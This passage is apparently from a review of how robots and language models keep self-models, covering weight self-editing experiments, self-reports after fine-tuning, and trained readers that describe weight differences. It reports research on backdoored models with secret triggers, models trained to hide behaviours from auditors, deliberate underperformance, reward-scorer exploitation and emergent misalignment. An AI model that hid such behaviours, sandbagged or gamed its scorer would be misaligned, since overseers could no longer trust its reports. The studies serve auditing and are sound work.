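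The glued actuators also show why a repair doesn't justify restoring an old self-model. One actuator had a stiffness of 0.36 newtons per millimetre when new, 0.30 after a cut and 0.39 after gluing. Another fell from 0.34 to 0.29 when cut and rose only to 0.30 when glued. All the links were whole again, but neither actuator had returned to its original stiffness.

### Self-models that fit the wrong evidence

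Hu and colleagues had no direct measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape, so they judged their self-model by comparing images, which they acknowledge is a compromise. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, found that comparing images can hide large errors. They gave a simulated seven-jointed arm two self-models that differed only in where the joints' axes lay. One model's axes came from images, and the other's came from separate measurements of the position of the arm's end.

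The two models produced images of similar quality, but their average errors in the position of the arm's end were 34.19 mm and 2.49 mm. Changing the background of the test images from white to black reversed which model scored better on image quality.

Checking a self-model against its own calculations was no better. Chen and Tan used each model to find joint angles that would reach a set of targets, with a calculated miss of about 0.03 mm. When the simulated arm carried out the movements, it missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and 2.3 mm with the measured ones. Self-tests must therefore measure what the self-model will be used for. A robot that needs to reach objects should test where its hand ends up, not only how well it can picture itself.

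### A language model that edits its own weights

In all these robots, the program that rebuilt the self-model ran on undamaged hardware. A language model that edits its own weights might have to examine the change using the same part that changed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, from November 2026, describes a model making such edits without any training procedure. The main experiments used Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

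At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 practice math problems and a summary of how it failed. In most of its failures, the model ran out of permitted tokens (words or pieces of words) before finishing its answer. Some of these answers repeated a few sentences over and over, even though the model had already found the right result. The answers it finished were usually correct.

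At each turn, the model briefly explains its reasoning and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads and replaces weights. It can test the original weights, the edited weights or both on practice problems. It can read hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A session allows up to 200 pieces of code and 20 requests to run the network. The software blocks training, so every new weight comes from code the model has written.

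One kind of edit weakens a direction in the hidden states. The model averages the hidden states from answers that finished and from answers that ran out of tokens, and takes the difference between the averages as a direction *u*, scaled to length 1. It then replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*

which reduces the part of the matrix's output that lies along *u* by a fraction α. In one session the model used α = 0.05 on two matrices in layer 8, after stronger edits to later layers had made its answers worse.

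### The paired test

The model evaluates an edit with a paired test, in which both versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices made in generating an answer. Suppose there are *m* problems with *n* answers each. Let *g*⁰ᵢⱼ be 1 if the original version's answer *j* to problem *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *g*¹ᵢⱼ be the same for the edited version. Then

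*d*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*g*¹ᵢⱼ − *g*⁰ᵢⱼ)

δ = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ

SE = √[ Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − δ)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ]

Here *d*ᵢ is the gain on one problem, δ is the average gain, and SE is its standard error, which measures how far δ might be off by chance. For example, if the gains on four problems are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the average gain is 12.5 percentage points but the standard error is about 24, so the test provides almost no evidence of a real gain. With 400 problems in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 2 points and the gain would be convincing.

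Giving both versions the same problems ensures that neither gets easier questions. Using the same random seeds helps less, because the software doesn't reproduce answers exactly. The same weights and seed can produce two answers that begin alike and then diverge, so comparing one answer from each version doesn't show what an edit caused.

In the main series of sessions, the researchers also reserved 300 practice problems that the model couldn't see. When the model had chosen an edit, they tested it on 256 of these and reported the result, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. They evaluated submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. Of the first eight sessions, five ended in withdrawal and three produced these edits:

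| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large change to one setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | A measured direction reversed in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | A small change to one setting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The last edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% and reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. That is strong evidence that the model improved on problems of this kind. The gain of 0.5 points in the first session could easily be due to chance.

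The paper presents the three results as steady improvement, but every session started from the original weights, used none of the earlier edits, and differed only in its random seed. Three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six.

### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, the researchers made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one of its weight matrices with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupt.

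The model's first hypothesis was that the damage was in the earliest layers, but its tests didn't support that. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix, which was in layer 30, and at most 162 in the others. The model limited every weight in that matrix to 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the test problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It also recovered 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on six sets of image tasks, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

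The model had found the damage but misjudged its extent, writing that "the corruption is systematic across nearly all layers". When the researchers later applied its change to the one damaged matrix alone, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems. The 19 unnecessary changes had therefore lowered the score by 22 percentage points. In its own tests, the model compared the repaired copy with a copy that solved nothing, so a partial repair looked like a clear success and gave the model little reason to doubt its diagnosis.

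The repair restored much of the copy's behaviour, but none of the 139,264 weights in the damaged rows returned to its original value. As with the glued actuators, a detailed description of the original would still be wrong about the repaired copy.

### How the smaller models failed

The researchers gave the same tasks to models from one family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None of them improved itself or repaired its damaged copy, and they failed at different stages.

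The 2-billion-parameter model never ran a test, and about 90% of its code failed. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", so its self-model was false before it had changed anything. The 4-billion-parameter model ran 17 paired tests on its own weights. In each test, the original version solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and withdrew them only at the end.

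The 9-billion-parameter model submitted the edit that reduced its accuracy to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy. While trying to repair its damaged copy, it also printed a measurement in which the damaged matrix differed from all the others by a factor of about eight, but it didn't comment on the difference.

The paper concludes that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The results are consistent with that, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The largest had ten, and more than half of those ended without a submitted edit. A smaller model might occasionally succeed with more attempts. The sessions better support the narrower claim that a test helps only if the system chooses suitable problems and acts on the result.

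### An unchanged version examines a changed one

Throughout a session, the model that reasons and writes code runs on the original weights. Its edits affect only the version it tests on problems, and the next session starts from the original weights again. The model is therefore more like an engineer studying a separate successor than a system keeping track of its own changes. This is clearest in the repair sessions, where the instructions state that the damage doesn't affect the model's own thinking.

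At the end of a session, the unedited version of the model describes its edit and gives its evidence. This description is in the session's transcript, but the procedure doesn't add it to the edited model's store of information about itself. In the reported experiments, nobody asked an edited model to describe its edit or whether it could tell that anything had changed. The paper lists letting the edited model study its own edit as future work. Researchers have studied whether models can report such changes without a transcript, but mainly in models that have undergone ordinary training.

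Keeping the examiner unchanged has a large practical advantage, because it can still test the edited version and undo a bad edit. The 9-billion-parameter model produced only garbled text after its edit, and it could hardly have done either if the edit had applied to the version running the session. The unchanged version acts as a fixed kernel throughout the session. If the edited version ran the next session, as the paper proposes, a flaw in its reasoning could affect both its edits and its judgment of them.

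Even an unchanged examiner can lose track of what it has done. In one early session, the 27-billion-parameter model decided to withdraw its edit and put the code to delete it in its last message. The software didn't run code in last messages, so the edit remained in storage. Anyone relying on that message would have been wrong about ten of the stored weight matrices.

An improvement in accuracy also doesn't confirm the model's explanation of the improvement. According to the model's explanation, the most successful edit made certain layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. The paired test supports the claim that the edit helps, but the edit might help for another reason. To rebuild the part of its self-model that describes mechanisms, the model would need tests for which rival explanations predict different results, like the tests that distinguished between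 the 2006 robot's candidate bodies.

### The cost of testing

Testing a large model takes time. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, one round of test answers took the 27-billion-parameter model about half an hour. In its first session, it made 7 of its 20 permitted runs and estimated the direction for its edit from a single pair of answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used all 20 runs and estimated the direction from 40 answers.

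But the tests with the lower limit measured something slightly different, because their unfinished answers were merely too long, while some of those at the higher limit were stuck in loops. The edit from the lower-limit session gained 7.3 points on the 39 problems the model had tested it on, but only 1.1 points on unseen problems with the higher limit. Some of that difference probably comes from the limit, and some from choosing the edit based on its results on those 39 problems.

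A small test can also fail to distinguish a good edit from a nearly useless one. In sessions 1 and 8, the check on the reserved problems showed the same gain of 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. On unseen problems, the gain was 0.5 points in session 1 and 6.6 in session 8. The check suggested that neither edit did harm, but it was not good enough to estimate how much either would help.

### What tests miss

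Tests directly measure a system's behavior only in the situations they cover. The researchers tried the repair on images, but judged the model's edits to its own weights by how they affected its performance on mathematics problems. An edit that makes a model finish mathematics problems sooner might also shorten its answers to medical questions, and these evaluations wouldn't detect that change. Because of the limit Moore proved for black boxes, a system needs some other reason, such as a proof about its code, to conclude that the results hold in untested cases.

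Rare failures are hard to find even within the tested range. If a failure occurs with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance that *N* tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

The evaluation on 490 problems used 3,920 answers, eight per problem. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a test of that size has about a 68% chance of missing it. The real chance of missing it is probably higher, because answers to the same problem aren't independent. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a system needs 2,995 independent tests, and it may need to repeat them after each rewrite. If a failure occurs only under a condition that never arises in the tests, such as after a certain date, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

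The test procedure may also be faulty, or the rewrite may have changed the procedure. When the 4-billion-parameter model tried to repair its damaged copy, it measured a version that it had already edited. Its own calculation also produced numbers too large for the format it was using. The model mistook this for a fault in the network and identified layer 21 as the source, but the damage was in layer 15.

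Paired tests protect against some errors of this kind, because both versions go through the same procedure. Suppose a rewrite damages the grading program so that it rejects 10% of correct answers at random. The original version's score would fall from 57.2% to about 51.5%, and the edited version's from 63.8% to about 57.4%. Both scores would understate ability, but the difference between them would be 5.9 points, close to the true 6.6. Paired tests don't protect against a fault that favours one version. If the grading program accepted every finished answer, an edit that made the model stop early would raise its score, whether or not its answers were right.

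A system could check its test procedure by storing an old version of itself along with that version's scores. If it runs the old version again after a rewrite and the scores differ by more than chance allows, something in the procedure has changed. This works only if the rewrite doesn't alter the stored version, its scores or the program that compares the scores.

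## Do language models know how training has changed them?

When a language model rewrote its own weights, nobody asked the edited version what had changed, but researchers have asked this of models that people fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For instance, a company might fine-tune a general-purpose model on its customer-service conversations so that the model answers in the company's style.

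Fine-tuning is a fair test of whether a self-model tracks a change, although it isn't self-modification, because people choose the examples and run the training. The examples usually show how the model should respond without describing the change. Afterwards, the model has to answer questions about itself using the altered weights. A model that had fine-tuned itself would be in the same position, although it might also have a record of the change it intended.

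Such a model's self-reports (its statements about its own behaviour, knowledge or internal states) could go out of date even though it has no separate file about itself that someone could forget to update. If the model is repeating facts it memorized in earlier training, such as "I give careful advice", its self-reports will stay the same when the advice gets worse, like the sorting program's text file. If it instead works them out from whatever now produces its responses, they will change along with its behaviour, as the calculator's description of division did. The changes would then carry over without anyone having designed them to.

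### Predicting responses after a change

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the first direct test. They started by training models to predict their own responses. Each question quoted a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked for a property of the response the model would give to it, such as the second letter. A model that would have continued the list with "China" should answer "h". Asking for a property kept the models from simply responding to the quoted prompt. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o initially got 32.6% of these questions right. After training on 30,000 examples, it got 49.4% right on sets of prompts that the training hadn't included.

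The researchers then fine-tuned this version of GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The prompts were ordinary, and none of them asked about hypothetical prompts. The training also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts, without necessarily making it match Claude. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

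The self-model had therefore moved in the right direction without any further training in self-prediction. But it wasn't very accurate. The two percentages add up to 57.1%, so at least 42.9% of the predictions matched neither version. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for the less capable GPT-3.5.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might use self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". It could internally produce that word, "Fuji", and then pick out the "u". Since it would use its current weights to produce "Fuji", its predictions would automatically reflect any change in those weights.

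Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict some things about their own responses. When asked about the tone of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. A model may be able to produce one word internally before it answers, but probably not a whole review. This is only a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't examine what happened inside the models. If it is right, the models made their successful predictions by testing themselves rather than by consulting a description of themselves.

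### Describing a learned tendency

Predicting single responses has little practical use, because anyone can run the prompt and see what the model does. A general description of the model's behavior, including whether it has become more willing to take risks, would be more useful. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe what they had learned, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Unlike Binder's models, they had not been trained to answer questions about themselves.

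In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such self-reports change back when the behaviour does. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it harmful much more broadly. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code, a step they call realignment.

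To measure actual harmfulness, the researchers used 320 prompts that invited harmful responses, collected ten responses to each, and kept only the most harmful one. To measure self-assessment, they asked the models to choose between pairs of words such as "harmless" and "harmful", or to rate themselves on a scale. In another version, they assigned a language to each of the two words, and the model had to answer an unrelated question in the language assigned to the word that described the model. They also asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harm, and the original models averaged 0.07 across the three measures.

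| Measure | Trivia models, misaligned | Trivia models, realigned | Code models, misaligned | Code models, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-assessed harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Harmful preferences | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The models' self-assessments rose and fell with their actual harmfulness, but not by the same amounts. After realignment, the trivia models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell by 77%, while the harmfulness of their responses fell by only 39%. The largest model's harmfulness score fell most of the way to normal, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models' average fell only from about 0.67 to about 0.56. The levels of the self-ratings and harmfulness scores aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things and counting only the worst of ten responses raises the harmfulness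 score. Still, the smaller models' self-reports greatly exaggerated their recovery, and a user who relied on them would have concluded that these models were nearly back to normal.

The code models gave weaker results throughout. Their self-assessments changed less, and the smallest one became slightly more harmful after realignment, going from 0.21 to 0.23. They also often produced irrelevant output such as programming instructions, which made their behaviour harder to score.

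### Correct reports without self-inspection

A model could report a change correctly without examining itself. Song and colleagues suggest how this might have happened in Betley's experiment. The text a model learns from before fine-tuning may already connect insecure code with statements about producing dangerous code. Training the model to write such code could then make those statements more likely too. A model that learned to write insecure code as exercises for security students might call itself dangerous for the same reason.

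Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their models may similarly have learned to describe themselves as misaligned as part of the misaligned behaviour. The trivia models' self-descriptions might have an even simpler explanation. If asked whether it is harmless or harmful, the original model would answer "harmless". A model that has learned to give wrong answers would answer "harmful", which happens to be true. Training on correct answers would then restore "harmless", whether or not the model's other behaviour had recovered.

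This would fit two details of the results. The trivia models' self-assessments changed more than the code models' did, and they looked most harmful when the models had to choose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number. It doesn't easily explain why the largest code model put itself at 0.66 on the scale from good to evil. Asking the trivia models about traits that training hadn't changed would help settle the matter, because a general habit of giving wrong answers would make those self-reports false.

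### The dispute over privileged access

Because of these alternatives, researchers argue about privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Binder and colleagues define introspection in terms of privileged access. A model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. For example, a model's report that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers would not count as introspection if its training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

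They tested this by training models to predict their own responses and each other's. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted them with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. Since each model beat the other at predicting itself, the difference can't come from one being more capable.

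Llama's predictions also contained information missing from its training examples, which gave only the most likely answer to each question. For example, if a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction of its answer's second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3.

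Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether it would give in to pressure from a user, for instance by changing its answer after "Are you sure?". It predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. In the published version of *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) add that it might be possible to work out a fact from the data even when another model fails to predict it.

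Song and colleagues also object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different, so a model could be best at predicting itself merely because its guesses resemble its own behaviour. Someone who guesses what they would order in a restaurant by thinking of an appealing meal will usually do better than a stranger. But an identical twin with the same tastes might do just as well, so the success wouldn't show privileged access. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that is almost the same as the first.

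Song and colleagues made such comparisons with 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

Δ = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

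The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's. After accounting for how similar the models were, the researchers found no such advantage. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

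The models judged grammar well by either method, so they had understood the questions. Their answers probably drew on general knowledge of English, which similar models share. Drawing on shared knowledge is another way a model can give a correct answer that looks like a report about itself.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Song's models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's also predicted themselves poorly before they were trained. Song and colleagues accept that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive result. Their study shows that a model can answer accurately without having privileged access to itself, but it doesn't rule out teaching a model to use information about itself.

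A model can keep track of its changes without privileged access if its self-reports change when its behaviour does, even if a twin could have made the same reports. Song and colleagues also found that, on the sentence pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. This is more worrying for tracking changes than a lack of privileged access, because fine-tuning might change the sentences a model tends to write while leaving its answers about those sentences much as they were. Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models, so their experiments don't show how often this happens.

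### Teaching a changed model to describe its weight difference

If a model's self-reports are unreliable, researchers can train it to make better ones. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with Diff Interpretation Tuning, which aims to describe in ordinary language how fine-tuning changed a model's weights.

Most of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small update called an adapter. Where the original model has a matrix *W*, the changed model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but if *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, the adapter needs only 8,192. Such an adapter has rank 1, and adding columns to *B* and rows to *A* increases the rank.

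In their main experiment, Goel and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They chose a topic, such as the American basketball league, and generated responses that kept referring to it.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model to respond in this way only when a prompt began with a secret trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432".
3. They repeated this with other topics and triggers until they had 4,760 weight differences, and set 100 aside for testing.
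4. They trained one further adapter, the reader, to make any of the other 4,660 fine-tuned copies answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
5. They added the finished reader to each of the 100 test copies and asked the same question.

In step 4, training looks for the reader *R* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*M*ᵢ ⊕ *R*, *q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *M*ᵢ is a fine-tuned copy, ⊕ means adding the adapter, *q*ᵢ is the question and *y*ᵢ is the right answer. *L* is large when the combined model gives the right answer a low probability. Only *R* changes during this training. Since the question and the reader are the same for every copy, only a copy's weight difference can make its answer differ from the others'. Memorizing a list of topics is therefore not enough, and the reader has to learn to turn a weight difference into words.

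The method worked very well on changes of the same kind. Another language model scored the answers on a five-point scale. The average was 4.76 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 4.82 for a version of Google's Gemma 3, each with 4 billion weights. Without the reader, the same copies scored 1.21 and 1.12. The reader also worked with a trigger it had not encountered before, an invisible character placed at random in the prompt, and the average score was 4.58.

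In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 100 news stories that elaborated on a single headline without stating it. A new reader had to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma, while copies without a reader scored 1.00.

But neither reader could do the other's task. The topic reader scored only 1.25 and 1.08 on headlines, and the headline reader scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the training data. A reader that recognizes only the kinds of change its designers anticipated would be unreliable at describing unexpected ones.

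The researchers also trained a reader to report the secret trigger. It found none of the 100 triggers in any of the five models they tried. They think this may be because finding an input is harder than finding an output. The model may be able to name the topic just by starting to behave as it would after the trigger, but to name the trigger it would have to work backwards through whatever process recognizes it. Similarly, someone reading a program that checks a password can easily see what happens after a correct one, but can't easily recover the password if the program stores it only in scrambled form.

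A model's self-model has a serious gap if the model can correctly report that it sometimes talks about basketball or writes insecure code, but can't report when it does so.

### More varied changes

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and many more kinds of behaviour. They made nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models that gave wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password, models that always followed a simple rule, and models that played down fire risks. They trained a reader on these models, then trained it further to give accurate reports rather than invented ones. As in Diff Interpretation Tuning, the changed model itself produces the reports with the help of an adapter.

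They tested the reader on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. The models had also been trained not to admit what they had learned. With the reader added, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. An AI agent that investigated the models with the reader as one of its tools identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

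The reader also partly worked on much stranger changes. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests if both the request and the answer were in code. For seven of the nine, the reader's reports led at least once to the correct conclusion that the model no longer refused such requests. None of the reports mentioned the codes. Another model had learned 52 ways of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its responses. With the reader, it reported 16 of them, up from 2, but it never stated their shared aim, which was to get high scores.

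These successes came with many false reports. For example, the reader reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that did not. When applied to the original model, it often falsely reported behaviours from its training examples. Being right at least once is therefore a weak standard. A person who sees ten different reports may not know which one to believe, so each report is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

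The readers may draw on information that the changed models already had but didn't normally express. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity of a single layer made the rate of correct reports 2.38 times as high as without a reader. An addition that simple can't contain much knowledge about how to decode weights. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters mostly bring out an existing ability, but they don't claim that the models introspect in Binder's sense.

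### Side effects of fine-tuning

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately taught a behaviour and then asked about it. Real fine-tuning often has side effects. A developer who trains a model on customer-service conversations may not notice that it has also become more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They compared each with its original model on 1,523 harmful requests, then trained readers to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as cyberattacks and fraud.

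Their new reader is still an adapter on the changed model, but at each layer it modifies, it receives two separate inputs: what the original weights would produce and what the fine-tuning adds. An ordinary adapter doesn't separately receive the fine-tuning's contribution, the part that contains the change.

The hardest test used both unfamiliar models and unfamiliar categories of harm. For Qwen-based models, the reader predicted the direction of the change correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer in the training data. For Gemma-based models, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. The Gemma reader seems to have reached its score mainly by favouring common answers. On a measure that gives each of the three possible answers equal weight, it scored 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing.

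Without a reader, the fine-tuned Qwen models were right 22.3% of the time and the fine-tuned Gemma models 31.8%, both below the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. Asking an ordinary fine-tuned model how its safety has changed therefore seems useless, although models can sometimes describe behaviours they were deliberately taught.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the changed models' internal activity. These did worse than the new reader on unfamiliar models, but slightly better when only the categories were unfamiliar. An outside observer who can measure a model's activity can therefore get much of the information without any self-report. Unlike a classifier, a reader can also describe the change in words. In a separate experiment with longer written reports, readers did much better than the changed models alone.

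### Outside readers

The changed model might not be the best one to describe the change, since the change could damage its ability to describe anything. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, therefore train a separate copy of the original model, the Imprint Reader, to describe weight differences. They temporarily add each difference to the Reader's weights, ask the combined model a general question about what has changed, and then remove the difference.

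The training included about 8,600 facts and the same number of behaviours. For facts, Chen and colleagues used only weight differences that let the changed model answer questions the original couldn't. To discourage invented reports, they also sometimes added nothing, or random noise, and trained the Reader to report that it had found no meaningful change.

On new weight differences, the Imprint Reader produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. Diff Interpretation Tuning scored far higher, but on a much easier task. Goel's topic reader always had to name a topic, whereas the Imprint Reader might have to state a particular fact without any hint about its subject.

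The Reader did get some information from the weights. On average, its loss on the correct description was 0.1255 lower per token when the researchers added the matching weight difference than when they added one from another change of the same type. That makes each token about 13% more likely, and a 20-token description about 12 times as likely. But a correct description that was extremely unlikely to begin with could still be too unlikely to appear in 100 attempts.

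Chen and colleagues also used this weak signal to edit the original model. They wrote a description of the change they wanted and used the Reader to find weights related to it. A description about maintaining safety raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 57.9% to 64.1%. One about relaxing its refusals lowered the share to 55.4%. In Maes's terms, this is a crude causal connection from the description to the system. It is far from reliable, because the description influences the edit but doesn't guarantee the result.

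*LoRAcles*, a 2026 paper, takes the separation further. Its readers are language models that receive another model's adapter weights as input, much as a model normally receives text, and answer questions about them. To create the training data, the researchers fine-tuned adapters on small sets of ordinary documents and asked questions about the documents. They didn't have to invent a behaviour for each adapter, and could train on up to 100,000 adapters.

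The resulting readers achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. They were also the first to have some success at naming triggers defined by meaning, such as a subject that sets off the behaviour. Goel's reader had failed to name triggers that were arbitrary three-digit codes. However, the new readers often reported changes that had not occurred, and they reported only the most prominent real ones.

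*LoRAcle*, the published description of a similar reader, tests whether the reader uses the weights or only guesses from general knowledge. The reader made the smallest errors with the right weights, larger ones with random input, and the largest with the weights of a different fine-tuned model. Since the wrong weights misled it more than noise did, it must have been using their content.

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone. An adapter represents a change as the product *BA*, and doubling every number in *B* while halving every number in *A* leaves that product the same. The same change therefore has infinitely many descriptions in terms of *B* and *A*, so Han and colleagues convert them all to a single standard form before giving them to the network. The network outputs labels and scores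 instead of a description in words, and these could fill in only a few entries of a self-model.

The table compares the readers that answer in words.

| Method | What does the reading | Results on unfamiliar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The changed model with an adapter | Good with new topics and triggers, almost useless for another kind of change |
| Introspection adapters | The changed model with an adapter | Right at least once for 50 of 56 models, with many false reports |
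| Yoshida's adapter | The changed model with an adapter that receives the change separately | 7.9 points better than the most common answer for Qwen, 0.9 points for Gemma |
| Imprint Reader | A separate copy of the original model, with the change added to it | Right at least once in 100 attempts for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours |
| LoRAcles | A separate model that takes the adapter's weights as input | Best results on the same 56 models, but invents changes and misses less prominent ones |

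Each of these readers is a kind of fixed kernel. People train it in advance, and it stays the same while the model it describes changes. A model could use one to rebuild its self-model after a rewrite, but only if the rewrite didn't change the reader and kept the model's structure similar enough for the reader to still work.

### Which changes the models report

Models report a change most reliably when it is a broad tendency that shows up in many responses, or when a reader has trained on similar changes. They often miss the conditions that trigger a behaviour, particular facts they have learned, and unintended side effects. Nearly all the correct reports are at the level of behaviour. The model that had learned to exploit its scoring system described many of its habits but not its goal. The Imprint Reader could find weights related to a behaviour, but none of the self-reports identified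 the changed weights or explained how the new mechanism worked.

Only Vaugrante's study tested self-reports across two opposite changes in behaviour, and two is a very short series. The readers all compare one changed version with one original. After *n* changes, the total weight difference is

θₙ − θ₀ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θₙ the current one, and each Δ one change. A reader that receives only this total can't recover the order of the changes. If a later change exactly cancels an earlier one, even a perfect reader will report that nothing has happened. That is true of the present version, but it leaves out the history.

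One could instead treat the latest version as the new original and train a new reader for it. This would take a lot of training, since Shenoy and colleagues needed hundreds of fine-tuned models to train theirs. It might also make older changes harder to detect. In one of their experiments, models reported two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviours came from fine-tuning after the reader's training. When the behaviours were already in the model that the reader was trained on, the rates were 8% and 10%.

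## What happens in agents that edit their own instructions and memory?

Many agents that modify themselves combine a language model whose weights stay fixed with editable files and programs. These include a prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each task), stored memories, tools such as a web browser, and the code that controls what the model reads and when it acts. Editing these parts takes much less computation than training the model, and the change can take effect at the next task.

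The files often include a written self-description. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents soul.py, an open-source program that stores an agent's identity in two text files. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, values, limits and style, and MEMORY.md is a log that grows after every exchange.

### A description that is also an instruction

Suppose SOUL.md contains the sentence "I give short answers". This describes the agent, but the language model also reads it before each task, which makes short answers more likely. If the agent changes "short" to "detailed", its answers will probably get longer, making the new sentence true as well.

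*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares such a file to a constitution. An agent that edits its file may behave differently straight away, whereas people can write that they are patient without becoming any more patient.

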